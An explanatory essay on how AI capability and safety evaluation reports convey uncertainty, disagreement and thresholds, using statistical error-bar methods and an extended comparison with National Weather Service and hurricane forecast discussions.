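# Reporting uncertainty, disagreement and conditional triggers in AI capability and safety evaluations

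## What an evaluation report has to tell its reader

An AI evaluation is a planned test, with a stated scoring method, of what an AI system can do or tends to do. It may be a few hundred multiple-choice questions on virology, or a practice computer network that the system has to break into. AI companies run these tests before they release a new model (the trained program behind a product like ChatGPT or Claude), and government institutes and independent research groups run them too. Some results concern how useful a model is for ordinary tasks. Others bear on whether it could help someone make a weapon or attack a hospital's computers. Because of these results, a company may withhold the model or release it with some abilities blocked.

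AI evaluation results are uncertain in several ways, and the people who act on them usually did not run the test. Weather forecasters face a similar problem every day, and they publish a discussion of where their models' predictions differ alongside the forecast. Reporting practices are less settled in AI evaluation. NIST, the US standards agency, has observed that many reports of benchmark results (scores on a fixed set of test tasks with a common scoring method) leave out the information about uncertainty that readers need to compare systems accurately.

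### The documents and their readers

Most evaluation results reach the public in a system card (sometimes called a model report), which a developer publishes with a model to describe its evaluations and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for instance, describes the tests the company ran before release. Part of its argument is that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low "alignment risk", the risk that a model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it.

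A risk report is a developer's written argument about how much risk its models pose, with supporting evidence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, commits it to publishing one every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company has on public release at a given date, rather than accompanying each new model as a system card does. It must describe the specific ways those models might do harm, the test results, the safeguards and how well they work, and why the company believes the benefits justify the remaining risk.

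Developers write both documents about their own products. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research group GovAI, welcomed risk reports as a gain in transparency but said that they still rely largely on self-reporting. This has led to interest in outside evaluators, organizations other than the developer that test a model or review the developer's claims. They include state bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and non-profits such as METR, which studies dangerous capabilities. An outside evaluator may still depend on the developer for access or money. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide by Canada's AI safety institute on the website of the federal industry department (ISED), asks evaluators to disclose any such relationship.

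Few of the readers who act on an evaluation report could repeat the test themselves. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally only hear about the decision, but they must also approve it when the company's case relies heavily on the risk that other developers' models pose anyway. Outside the company, regulators use the results to decide what to require, and businesses use them to decide what to install.

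### From a score to a decision

A test produces a score, which is used to make a claim about capability, then a claim about risk, and finally a decision to release or restrict the model. An invented example shows what each step adds.

A developer gives a new model 50 small programs, each with a planted security flaw. The model finds 30 of the flaws, a score of 60%. That score describes only those 50 programs, and it is already a little uncertain. Another 50 of the same kind might have given 52% or 70%, and the grader (often another AI model) may have marked some answers wrongly.

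The developer then writes that the model can find flaws in small programs but not in large commercial software. Nobody tested the model on large commercial software. The model had ten minutes per exercise and a basic harness (the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test). With two hours and a better harness, it might have found 45 of the flaws. It might also have seen some of the programs during training and remembered the answers.

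The claim that the model would not significantly help criminals break into company networks depends on facts that the exercises could not measure, such as how good the criminals' current tools are and whether finding the flaw is the hard part of the crime.

Finally, the developer releases the model to everyone, with a filter that blocks requests for working attack code. The outcome now also depends on the filter. Someone also had to judge how much remaining risk is acceptable given the benefit, and more testing can inform that judgment but cannot settle it.

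Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that treating a benchmark score as evidence of capability is an inference, which requires the evaluator to already have a theory, usually unstated, of what being capable at the task means. This step seems the easiest of these to overlook, because people tend to read a score as a direct measurement, like a temperature.

Nor does careful work on each step guarantee a sound conclusion at the end. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, puts the point in a formula,

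$$Warr(C_1) \wedge Warr(C_2) \not\Rightarrow Warr(C_2 \circ C_1),$$

which reads: good grounds for one inference and good grounds for another do not add up to good grounds for running the two in succession. One study may show that a model answers legal questions well when it has the relevant text in front of it. Another may show that lawyers catch the errors in memos drafted with a product built on that model. Both can be right, and still the first supplies nothing that the second needs, because a bare model and a lawyer working with a product are different things under test. Reynolds therefore asks whether the end of one inference matches the start of the next in five respects: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Where they don't match, the evaluator owes a separate argument to bridge the gap. In the invented example the gap between planted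 flaws and company networks fails on at least three of the five.

A report should take particular care to specify what was tested. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for turning test evidence into deployment decisions, states that such decisions concern a system, not a model. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model in two configurations. Fable is on general release, with extra safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has different safeguards. A score for the underlying model is therefore weak evidence of what a member of the public can get Fable to do.

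OpenAI went through the later steps in public in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a coming model, Astra. "Critical" is a threshold, a level of capability or risk at which a developer has said that stronger safeguards or another response are due. On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra met the threshold and could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model the same day with stronger protections, a decision that readers could not have inferred from the word "critical". It had already announced that the most advanced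 cyber capabilities would go first to a group of testers.

### Sampling error, analytic choices and the untested

Sampling error is the uncertainty that comes from testing on a limited number of tasks or attempts. Evaluators usually express it as a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method whose ranges would contain the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. In ISED's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. If a rival model scores 87, there may be no statistical reason to call it better. The same calculation for the invented result of 30 out of 50 gives roughly 46% to 72%. A larger set of exercises would narrow that range.

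A larger test set would not remove the effect of the evaluator's own choices. The evaluator chooses the wording of the instructions, the time limit, the harness, the rule for marking an answer correct and the method of analysis, and another competent team could choose differently and get a different score from the same model. Jo and Wilson showed by experiment that reported performance can depend strongly on the assumptions in the analysis alone. The evaluator also chooses the elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, training and computing budget used to bring out a model's best performance. To measure this dependence, the evaluator can rerun the test or the analysis with other defensible choices and report how much the result changes.

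Uncertainty also comes from what nobody tested, such as other languages, tasks that take a week, or a user who keeps trying after a hundred refusals. The interval around the score doesn't include this uncertainty. An evaluator could reduce some of it with another test, but some reflects gaps in what the whole field currently knows. For example, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the members of an international network on AI evaluation, nine countries and the European Union, agree that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models, but acknowledge that they have no settled best practice for doing so.

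### Likelihood and analytic confidence

Likelihood is how probable an event or claim is judged to be. Analytic confidence, a term from intelligence work, is how good the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment are. Two invented lines show the difference:

Two evaluation reports could both give about a 10% chance that a model can plan an attack on a power grid. Confidence in that estimate would be high if three expert teams had spent a month trying to make the model do so, and low if one team had tried for an afternoon.

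Both lines give the same likelihood, but a sensible reader would order more tests before relying on the second, because another afternoon's work could change the 10% substantially.

Risk scientists make much the same distinction. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) separates a stated probability from the "strength of knowledge" behind it, which helps people outside the assessment team decide, for example, whether to gather more data. An assessment can be good even when the knowledge behind it is weak, because the assessors may have made the best possible use of the available evidence. The paper also suggests giving probabilities as ranges, such as a 25% to 50% chance of inaccurate output instead of 40%. A range shows that the evaluator is unsure but not why, and a reader deciding whether to act now or wait for more tests needs to know the reason.

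In February, Anthropic (2026) had to separate its conclusion about a model from its confidence in that conclusion. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the company's threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but wrote in the same notice that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Rather than rely on its conclusion alone, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

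The same distinction clarifies disputes. In its risk report of that month, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR was objecting to the support for the conclusion, and a poorly supported conclusion can still be true. Someone who heard only that METR disagreed might think METR had found the risk to be high.

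### What a bare headline leaves out

A headline finding without any of this information can falsely reassure people. Reynolds recalls that vendors of legal research software advertised their tools as free of hallucinations (invented facts or citations) because of how they had built them, but an independent evaluation later measured hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. Weak elicitation can also give false reassurance in safety tests. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), the international network's guide for outside evaluators, warns that a model may have capabilities it does not display under default settings, so it may fail a test because the testers gave it poor tools.

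A report can just as easily cause false alarm. A model that met the test questions in training may score higher than it would on new ones, which makes it look more dangerous on a test of weapons knowledge. The same fault would make it look safer on a test of whether it refuses harmful requests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, criticises developers for claiming performance "above human average" without defining which humans. Beating the average undergraduate is a very different finding from beating the average virologist. OpenAI's phrase in August, "cannot rule out", describes the state of the evidence. Readers can as easily take it to mean "has" as "probably hasn't", and neither would have been a fair reading at that date.

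An evaluator can prevent most of this by including four statements in addition to the headline finding. One is how uncertain the finding is. For the 50 exercises, that means reporting the range from 46% to 72%, how much the score changed with a longer time limit, and how confident the evaluators are in their claim about commercial software, and why.

Readers also need to know who or what disagrees with the report's conclusions. A second team may interpret the same results differently, or a second test may give a conflicting result. When Anthropic puts a risk report through external review, its policy is to ask the reviewer to state whether they disagree with any key claim and why, so that the disagreement and the reasons for it are public.

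A report should also state what would change the finding. An indicator is an observation that would make a judgment more or less likely to be right. A trigger is an indicator with a stated value and a stated response, such as "If the model finds a flaw in any of ten commercial programs, the developer will block security work for new users". In UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's evaluation institute, INESIA, advises evaluators to ask before they start which results would change the next step. Developers do not always publish an answer. Anthropic's results on biological weapons for Claude Mythos 5.2 were moderately higher than for earlier models, but the company judged that they were still below its next threshold. Reviewing these results in November 2026, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgment in *Fable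 and Mythos 5.2* but complained that readers could not tell "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold".

The last statement is what remains unknown. It is the easiest to omit because an untested question leaves no row in a table of results. If a report lists no flaws in commercial software, the evaluators may have found none or may not have tested it. Only they know which, so they have to state it in the report.

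## How weather forecasters report disagreement between models

Like a bare benchmark score, a forecast such as "rain on Thursday, high of 55" doesn't explain how it was produced. Each local office of the US National Weather Service publishes a short public forecast and, at least twice a day, an Area Forecast Discussion, in which the forecasters on duty explain how they arrived at the forecast. They write mainly for government agencies, officials whose work depends on the weather, and the media, but anyone can read the discussions online.

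### The forecast and its discussion

The National Weather Service's *WFO Public Weather Forecast Products Specifications* (directive NWSI 10-503, 2020) sets the rules for these discussions. Forecasters should describe the main forecasting problem of the day and how they solved it, the reasons for any warning, and the likely timing of events. They should say how confident they are and mention possibilities that other products leave out. Where computer models differ, they should describe the differences and say which model looks most correct and why. They should also explain any large departure from automated model output and any significant change since the last forecast. Readers can then see whether new data or a new judgment changed the forecast.

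The directive has no scale for confidence, so "low confidence" may mean different things in different offices.

The Weather Prediction Center, a national office, publishes a discussion about the models alone. According to its *About the Model Diagnostics Discussion*, a meteorologist compares US, European, British and Canadian models for each significant weather system over the next three and a half days, reviews their recent trends and biases, and states a preference. Because some models' results arrive later than others, the meteorologist issues a first comparison and finalizes the preference two hours later.

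*Communicating Forecast Uncertainty*, an older National Academies review of the agency's practice, found that most public forecasts contained little or no useful information about uncertainty. Forecast discussions were one of the few places where a human forecaster assessed uncertainty, but many were too technical for general readers, and the review recommended plain English.

Their example of the harm this omission can cause is the 1997 flood in Grand Forks, North Dakota. The Weather Service issued its outlook for the river as two numbers, and residents generally did not realize that the water could go much higher. The river rose several feet above the forecast and caused major damage. Yet the crest was within the normal error range for such forecasts, which the agency could have published but did not. The reviewers claimed only that a fuller forecast "may" have led to better decisions.

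Some offices have recently reorganized their discussions to make them easier to use. The National Weather Service's *Transitioning to a New Format for the Area Forecast Discussion* (2025) announced that from January 2026 the Raleigh office would open its discussions with key messages about hazards instead of going through the week in order.

### Why agreement between models can mislead

Nobody can measure the atmosphere exactly, and small errors in the starting conditions grow as a forecast runs. Forecasters therefore use an ensemble, a set of forecasts (called members) made from varied starting conditions or different models. The main US ensemble has 31 members and the main European one has 50. If the members stay close together, small errors at the start probably don't matter much that day, but if they scatter, the forecast is uncertain.

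But members of the same ensemble usually share a model, and they can share its faults. Suppose the error of run *i* has two parts, a bias *b* common to all the runs and a part *u<sub>i</sub>* of its own. The error of the average of *n* runs is then

$$\bar{e} = b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i.$$

More runs shrink the second term but don't change *b*. The spread between the runs doesn't reveal *b* either, because *b* shifts them all by the same amount. If a model makes the winds over the Atlantic too strong, 50 runs could predict storm positions within 30 miles of one another that are all 150 miles too far east. Running the model 500 times would make the forecast look more certain without correcting that error.

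Forecasters guard against this by comparing ensembles from different centers and by combining several models into a consensus. A simple consensus is the average of the models. For a corrected consensus, forecasters give more weight to models that have done well in the past and try to remove the models' known biases. This requires a long record of the models' errors.

Different models can share inputs, which makes their forecasts less independent. The National Hurricane Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models* (2026) lists two US hurricane models, HWRF and HMON, that take their starting conditions from the GFS, the main US global model. Agreement between HWRF and the GFS is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two fully independent models.

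Averaging also works badly when the models' forecasts fall into two groups. If half the models predict that a storm will move northeast and half predict that it will move west, the average track runs between the two, where no model predicts the storm will go.

### A split forecast: Melissa, October 2025

On the morning of 21 October 2025, Tropical Storm Melissa formed in the Caribbean with winds of 50 mph. The models agreed that it would slow down and turn north over the next two days, passing close to Haiti and Jamaica, but they diverged after that. In the GFS and HWRF, Melissa moved northeast through a gap in the belt of high pressure, while in the other models it stalled or drifted west. The National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 1* (2025) describes this disagreement by direction and gives no distance in miles.

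The forecasters then checked the members of three ensembles, from the GFS, the European center ECMWF and Google DeepMind. In most members, Melissa stayed in the Caribbean through the weekend. The forecasters drew the official track between the DeepMind average and a corrected consensus called HCCA, and wrote that the track was "quite uncertain" beyond a couple of days. They called Melissa's strength quite uncertain too, because it depended on the track. For the fifth day they forecast an 80 mph hurricane south of Haiti. They repeated the warning about uncertainty in the key messages for the public, and issued a hurricane watch for part of Haiti and a tropical storm watch for Jamaica while the models still disagreed.

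The next afternoon, forecaster Philippe Papin attributed the split to how tall each model made the storm, in the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 6* (2025). In the GFS and HWRF, Melissa became deep and upright, so westerly winds high in the atmosphere pushed it north or northeast. In ECMWF's model and the two versions of HAFS, a newer US hurricane model, the storm stayed shallow and tilted and kept moving northwest.

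Papin favored the models that predicted Melissa would stay weak for the next day or two. Satellite images showed its low-level center exposed west of its thunderstorms, and he expected the winds to keep the storm tilted for another 24 to 36 hours. He shifted the official track west, but kept it north and east of the ECMWF and HAFS tracks, close to HCCA and the DeepMind average. The forecast position for 26 October moved by a little over 100 nautical miles, and the wind forecast for the fifth day rose to 130 mph.

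He called this a "low confidence track forecast other than Melissa maintaining a slow motion". The exception was useful to people in Jamaica and Haiti because a slow storm brings prolonged rain and wind, so they had reason to prepare before anyone knew which group of models was right. A single confidence rating for the whole forecast would have hidden that he was more confident about the slow motion than about the rest of the track.

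Papin had also stated the physical condition his choice depended on, so other forecasters could check it. A day later, the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 10* (2025) reported that the storm still had a significant tilt and slightly weaker winds, as the models he favored had assumed.

Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October as a Category 5 hurricane, the highest category. *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* (Reinhart) gives a preliminary toll of 93 deaths across the Caribbean, 45 of them in Jamaica. *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) reports that the track forecast made four days before landfall was off by about 11 nautical miles. Five-day forecasts for Melissa were off by around 100 nautical miles on average, about half the usual error. The National Hurricane Center also gave almost three days' notice of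 a Category 5 landfall.

The 11-mile figure comes from one forecast of one storm, and explaining a disagreement well does not guarantee an accurate forecast. A month earlier, the models disagreed about whether Imelda would approach the southeastern US coast or stay out at sea. Reinhart recounts that early official forecasts brought it closer to the coast than it came. The disagreement helped show where more data was needed. A research aircraft flew around both Imelda and the nearby storm Humberto on a single flight, which nobody had tried before, to improve the models' input data.

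### The hurricane cone

Most people see a hurricane forecast as a map with a widening cone. The Center draws a circle around each forecast position of the storm's center, from 12 hours to five days ahead, and shades the area the circles sweep out. Each circle is sized so that two-thirds of the Center's track errors over the previous five years would fall inside it. For Atlantic storms in 2026, the radius is 39 nautical miles at one day, 95 at three days and 200 at five.

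Because the radii come from past storms, the cone doesn't show how uncertain the current forecast is. On the day Papin reported low confidence, Melissa's circles were the same size as those of every other Atlantic storm that season. Readers had to open the discussion to learn that this forecast was less certain than most.

The cone also shows only where the storm's center may go, and the center is expected to fall outside a given circle about one time in three. Many people read the cone as the boundary of the danger, a mistake researchers call the containment effect. Henson (2026), in *Check out the brand-new hurricane ‘cone of uncertainty’ graphics arriving this season*, describes a survey of more than 2,800 Floridians that Scotney Evans and colleagues published in 2022. Nearly half assumed that the cone showed every possible track, and on some points better-educated respondents were more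 likely to be wrong.

Hurricane Ian showed the danger in 2022, when it came ashore near Fort Myers less than 36 hours after the official forecast track had pointed to Tampa Bay. The center was near the right-hand edge of the cone, and the storm surge caused major flooding well beyond it. But the survey measured what people understood, so it doesn't show how many would have acted differently with a better map.

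In 2026 the National Hurricane Center began to show inland as well as coastal warnings on the map. It is also testing a new cone, described in its *Experimental Tropical Cyclone Forecast Cone Graphic*, that separates errors in speed (the storm runs ahead of or behind the forecast) from errors in direction (it veers left or right). The new cone uses ellipses instead of circles, with axes based on the 90th percentile of each kind of error over five years. At four or five days most of the error is in timing, so the new cone is much longer than the old one but only slightly wider. A much wider cone would include many more people who then saw no damage, and some might stop paying attention.

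The Center expects each ellipse to contain the storm's center 90% of the time. The actual rate will depend on how the Center scales the axes. If each half-axis were simply the 90th percentile of one kind of error, and the errors were independent and normally distributed, the ellipse would contain the center only about 74% of the time, because a forecast can be moderately wrong in both respects at once. A few seasons of results will show whether 90% is right. The Center is taking comments on the design until 30 November 2026.

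### What AI weather models have changed

The Center first used AI-based models in its daily forecasting in the 2025 season. A traditional model solves the physical equations of the atmosphere on a supercomputer. An AI weather model learns patterns from decades of past weather and applies them to current conditions, which takes far less time.

The table shows average Atlantic track errors in 2025, in nautical miles, from the full review of the season by Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*. Every row covers the same set of forecasts. The baseline is a simple statistical model that uses data on how past storms moved and how the current one is moving, but no data on the present state of the atmosphere.

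| Forecast | 1 day | 3 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 31 | 81 | 169 |
| Google DeepMind ensemble average | 26 | 67 | 173 |
| HCCA corrected consensus | 31 | 87 | 162 |
| ECMWF | 38 | 103 | 175 |
| GFS | 46 | 129 | 362 |
| Baseline | 89 | 294 | 429 |
| *Number of forecasts* | *170* | *103* | *59* |

DeepMind's model did better than the human forecasters at one and three days and slightly worse at five. In the eastern Pacific it had a clear lead from two days onward. These results are more mixed than the preliminary figures. In November 2025, Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* reported that DeepMind's model was at that point the best for both track and intensity in both oceans. In the final figures, several other models beat it on intensity in the eastern Pacific at longer range. It also missed the first storms of the season, and its five-day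 results come from a small sample of 59 forecasts covering a handful of storms.

In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett cautions against judging a model by one storm and says that the official forecast beats any individual model over many storms. For Atlantic tracks in 2025, however, at least one model did as well as or better than the official forecast at most forecast times. He values AI models mainly because they make different kinds of errors from physics models, which makes them a more independent check. They are also fast enough that forecasters may soon have thousands of possible outcomes to compare. By June 2026, the National Hurricane Center had added DeepMind's model to its simple consensus for both track and intensity.

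An AI model's disagreement with other models is harder to explain. Papin could give a physical reason for the split between the GFS and ECMWF and test it against satellite images. He used the DeepMind average to help place the track, but gave no physical reason for where that average lay. Hogsett says researchers are still working on ways to show forecasters why an AI model produced its answer. AI models may also share errors, since nearly all those on the Center's list were trained on the same reconstruction of past weather, ERA5.

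### Checking forecasts against outcomes

Forecasters can weigh one model against another because they find out within days which was right. The Center issues a forecast for each active storm every six hours, with positions for up to five days ahead. In 2025 it issued 240 forecasts in the Atlantic alone. After the season it compares each forecast with the "best track", its final reconstruction of where the storm went and how strong it was.

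The Center also asks how hard the storms were to predict. It calculates skill as the percentage by which a forecast improves on the baseline:

$$\text{skill} = 100 \times \frac{e_{\text{baseline}} - e_{\text{forecast}}}{e_{\text{baseline}}}.$$

By this measure, the five-day tracks in the table have a skill of about 59% for ECMWF and about 16% for the GFS. For wind speed, the skill of the official five-day forecasts rose from about 32% to 46% in 2025, even though their error was 50% above its recent average. The baseline's error had risen by 90%, because many storms strengthened suddenly.

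Regularly checking forecasts against what happened also exposes biases that no ensemble spread would reveal. In 2025, the Center's five-day forecasts of Atlantic storm positions were on average 120 nautical miles too far to the east-northeast, a large part of the total error of 162 nautical miles. That bias had averaged only 11 nautical miles over the previous five years, so the larger bias in 2025 may have come from that season's storms.

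Forecasters' stated probabilities are also checked against what happened. Several times a day, forecasters estimate the chance that a patch of disturbed weather will become a tropical storm or depression. If their estimates are well calibrated, about 70% of the patches given a 70% chance will become one. Cangialosi and colleagues found that the Atlantic estimates for the next two days were generally well calibrated in 2025, though slightly too low between 70% and 90%, which forecasters can correct for in later estimates.

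AI evaluators rarely get this kind of correction. Someone who judges that a model would not significantly help criminals break into company networks may never learn whether they were right, because victims often can't tell what tools an attacker used and the developer may replace the model within months. The judgment can also change the outcome, whereas a forecast does not change the weather. If a developer blocks a dangerous ability because of a warning and no attack follows, the warning may have been correct or needless.

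Developers could still build a track record on questions whose answers become known. Before a release, a developer could publish the probability that outside testers will get past its filter within a month, and then publish the result. After several dozen releases, readers could check whether events it gave a 20% chance happened about 20% of the time. That record would be much less useful for judging its estimates for rare catastrophes. The Hurricane Center has a milder version of this problem. Its forecasters could compare their Melissa forecast with those for only three other recent Category 5 landfalls.

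## Measurement error in evaluation scores

An AI evaluator can estimate a score's sampling error from the test itself, even without a record of past outcomes to check against.

### The margin on a pass rate

The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error. If a model attempts *n* unrelated tasks once each and passes a share *p* of them,

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a score of 60% on 200 tasks, the standard error is about 3.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, or about 7 points, so it runs from 53% to 67%. Halving that margin would take 800 tasks, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks.

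In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) applied the standard statistics of experimental science to language model tests, which few AI evaluators were doing at the time. Miller, who works at Anthropic, criticized developers for printing the highest score in bold without checking whether chance could explain the lead. He asked them to report the number of questions and the standard error with every score. Much of the later work on the subject builds on his paper or disputes it.

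### Tasks that come in groups

Test writers often produce tasks in groups, such as several questions about one passage or several flaws planted in one program. A model that understands the passage will tend to get all its questions right, so the fifth question adds less information than the first. For groups of equal size *m*, with a correlation *ρ* between results in the same group, the standard error becomes

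$$SE_{\text{grouped}} = SE \times \sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

If the 200 tasks come from 40 programs with five flaws each, and *ρ* is 0.3, the multiplier is the square root of 2.2, or about 1.48, and the margin grows from 7 points to 10. The 200 tasks then carry about as much information as 91 unrelated ones. If *ρ* were 1, they would carry as much as 40, one for each program.

Miller gives a more general formula that allows for groups of different sizes, and he applied it to real results from Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions in 588 groups, the standard error tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which sets the same 250 school maths problems in ten languages, it nearly doubled. That implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of a problem, so the 0.3 in the example is realistic. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error rose by only a tenth.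 An evaluator can't know in advance how much the correction will matter, but it is easy to calculate from the results.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Now let a second model take the same 200 tasks (unrelated ones again) and pass 66%. From the two totals alone, an evaluator would combine the standard errors,

$$SE_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2},$$

and get 4.8 points. The second model's lead of 6 points would then have an interval from about −3 to +15, and it might be no better at all.

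But both models probably failed many of the same hard tasks, and the evaluator can use this by comparing them task by task. Say the second model passed 20 tasks that the first failed, and the first passed 8 that the second failed. On the other 172 they had the same result. If *b* and *c* are the two counts of disagreements, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}},$$

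which comes to 2.6 points. The interval for the lead is now about 1 to 11 points. The scores haven't changed, but the evaluator can now say that the second model is probably better at tasks of this kind.

Miller compares two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show how statistical analysis can change the apparent winner. Dreadnought leads on two of three tests, by about 3 points each, and Galleon leads on the third by 2.5. After pairing the models' scores on each question, and correcting for groups of related questions where necessary, only Galleon's lead is too large to attribute to chance, because that test has 5,000 questions. Outside readers can repeat this analysis only if someone publishes the results for each question.

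Evaluators can also use the formula before a test to find out whether it is worth running. Under Miller's assumptions, a test needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point difference between two models. Many tests of dangerous capabilities are far smaller, so they can detect only large differences.

### A fixed benchmark and the wider population of tasks

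A model may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. If an evaluator runs every task *K* times and averages the results, the variance of the final score (the square of its standard error) is

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\overline{\sigma^2}}{K}\right).$$

*x* is the model's true success rate on a task, so Var(*x*) measures how much difficulty varies between tasks. The other term is the average variance between repeated attempts at the same task. Repeating each task more times shrinks this term but doesn't change Var(*x*).

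Whether the margin of error should include Var(*x*), the variance from the choice of questions, depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report also known as AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, which evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well the model does on the benchmark's own questions, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions that might have been included. For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed, so the only uncertainty is whether the model would answer them the same way again. The interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it must also account for chance in which questions were included.

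The table shows the 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for a 60% score on 200 unrelated tasks, assuming two-thirds of the variance in single attempts comes from differences between tasks.

| Runs per task | Margin for these 200 tasks | Margin for all similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 5.6 |

As the number of runs increases, the margin in the middle column falls towards zero, but the margin in the right column stays above about 5.5 points unless the evaluator adds new tasks. An evaluator who ran the 200 tasks 20 times, treated the 4,000 results as independent and reported a margin of 1.5 points would be wrong on either reading.

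Some evaluators try to make scores vary less by lowering the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words. Miller advises against this because the model may behave differently at the new setting, and because the variance may move from repeated attempts at the same question to differences between questions, where more attempts can't reduce it. In one of his examples, a true/false test, lowering the temperature triples the smallest variance an evaluator can reach.

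NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, describes pairs of models whose accuracy differs significantly on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, but whose generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy across the wider population of similar questions, may not. A buyer who cares only about the benchmark questions could choose between the models on that basis, but a claim that one model is better at science needs the wider interval for generalized accuracy. Even that interval covers only questions like those in the benchmark. Test writers rarely draw questions at random, so the wider population is partly assumed, and it certainly doesn't extend from planted flaws to a company's network.

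### Statistical models of models and tasks

Keller and colleagues propose that evaluators estimate the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the AI models together, with a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM). In its simplest form, the probability *p<sub>ij</sub>* that AI model *i* answers question *j* correctly is

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_i - d_j, \qquad d_j \sim N(0, \tau^2),$$

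where *a<sub>i</sub>* is the model's ability and *d<sub>j</sub>* the question's difficulty. The analyst treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve with standard deviation *τ*. Keller and colleagues fitted models of this type to the answers of 22 AI models on three benchmarks. For generalized accuracy, the estimates came out close to those from simple averaging, with narrower intervals. That gain depends on extra assumptions, such as the bell curve, which may be wrong, although the method provides some ways to check them.

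The difficulty estimates for GPQA-Diamond were only weakly related to the difficulty labels the question writers had assigned. A set of models averaged about 83% on two tasks from another benchmark, reading simple tables and judging formal arguments. On the table task, their results varied less between attempts at the same question, but more between questions, than on the argument task. An evaluator who wants a better estimate of table reading should therefore write more questions before running more repeats.

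*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a related method from UK AISI, uses hierarchical Bayesian models to analyse tests with very few results. In a Bayesian analysis, the analyst states a range of plausible values (the prior) before seeing the data, which then narrow or shift that range. A hierarchical model follows the structure of the test, with attempts grouped within tasks, tasks within subjects, and subjects within an overall score. The estimates at each level draw on results from the other levels, which statisticians call partial pooling.

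Suppose a model passes all four tasks in a category. Its raw score is 100%, but four tasks are too few to justify that estimate. If the model's results in other categories carry as much weight as ten tasks at 60%, the pooled estimate is (4 + 6) / (4 + 10), or about 71%. A full analysis sets this weight from the data, based mainly on how much the categories differ. The more similar they are, the more strongly the estimate moves towards their average.

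A Bayesian analysis can also give the probability that a model's true success rate is above a threshold. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a developer who starts to worry when a model scores above 25% on a test, and ask whether 24.9% is really safe and 25.1% dangerous. If a model passes 30 tasks out of 100, a Bayesian analysis with a flat prior gives about an 88% chance that its true rate is above 25%. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't give that probability, though people often read it as if it did.

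Luettgau and colleagues accept Miller's error bars as a start, but object that his formulas need 20 to 30 results in each group, which evaluators cannot always afford when a single task may cost hundreds of dollars to run. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 comparison of four methods on tests where the AI system acts over many steps, supports them. Its hierarchical Bayesian estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from the next most careful method. The paper also promotes the HiBayES software, so an independent test would carry more weight. The choice of method matters less when data are plentiful. When comparing two models on thousands of questions, UK AISI's *HiBayES* reports differences similar to those from conventional tests.

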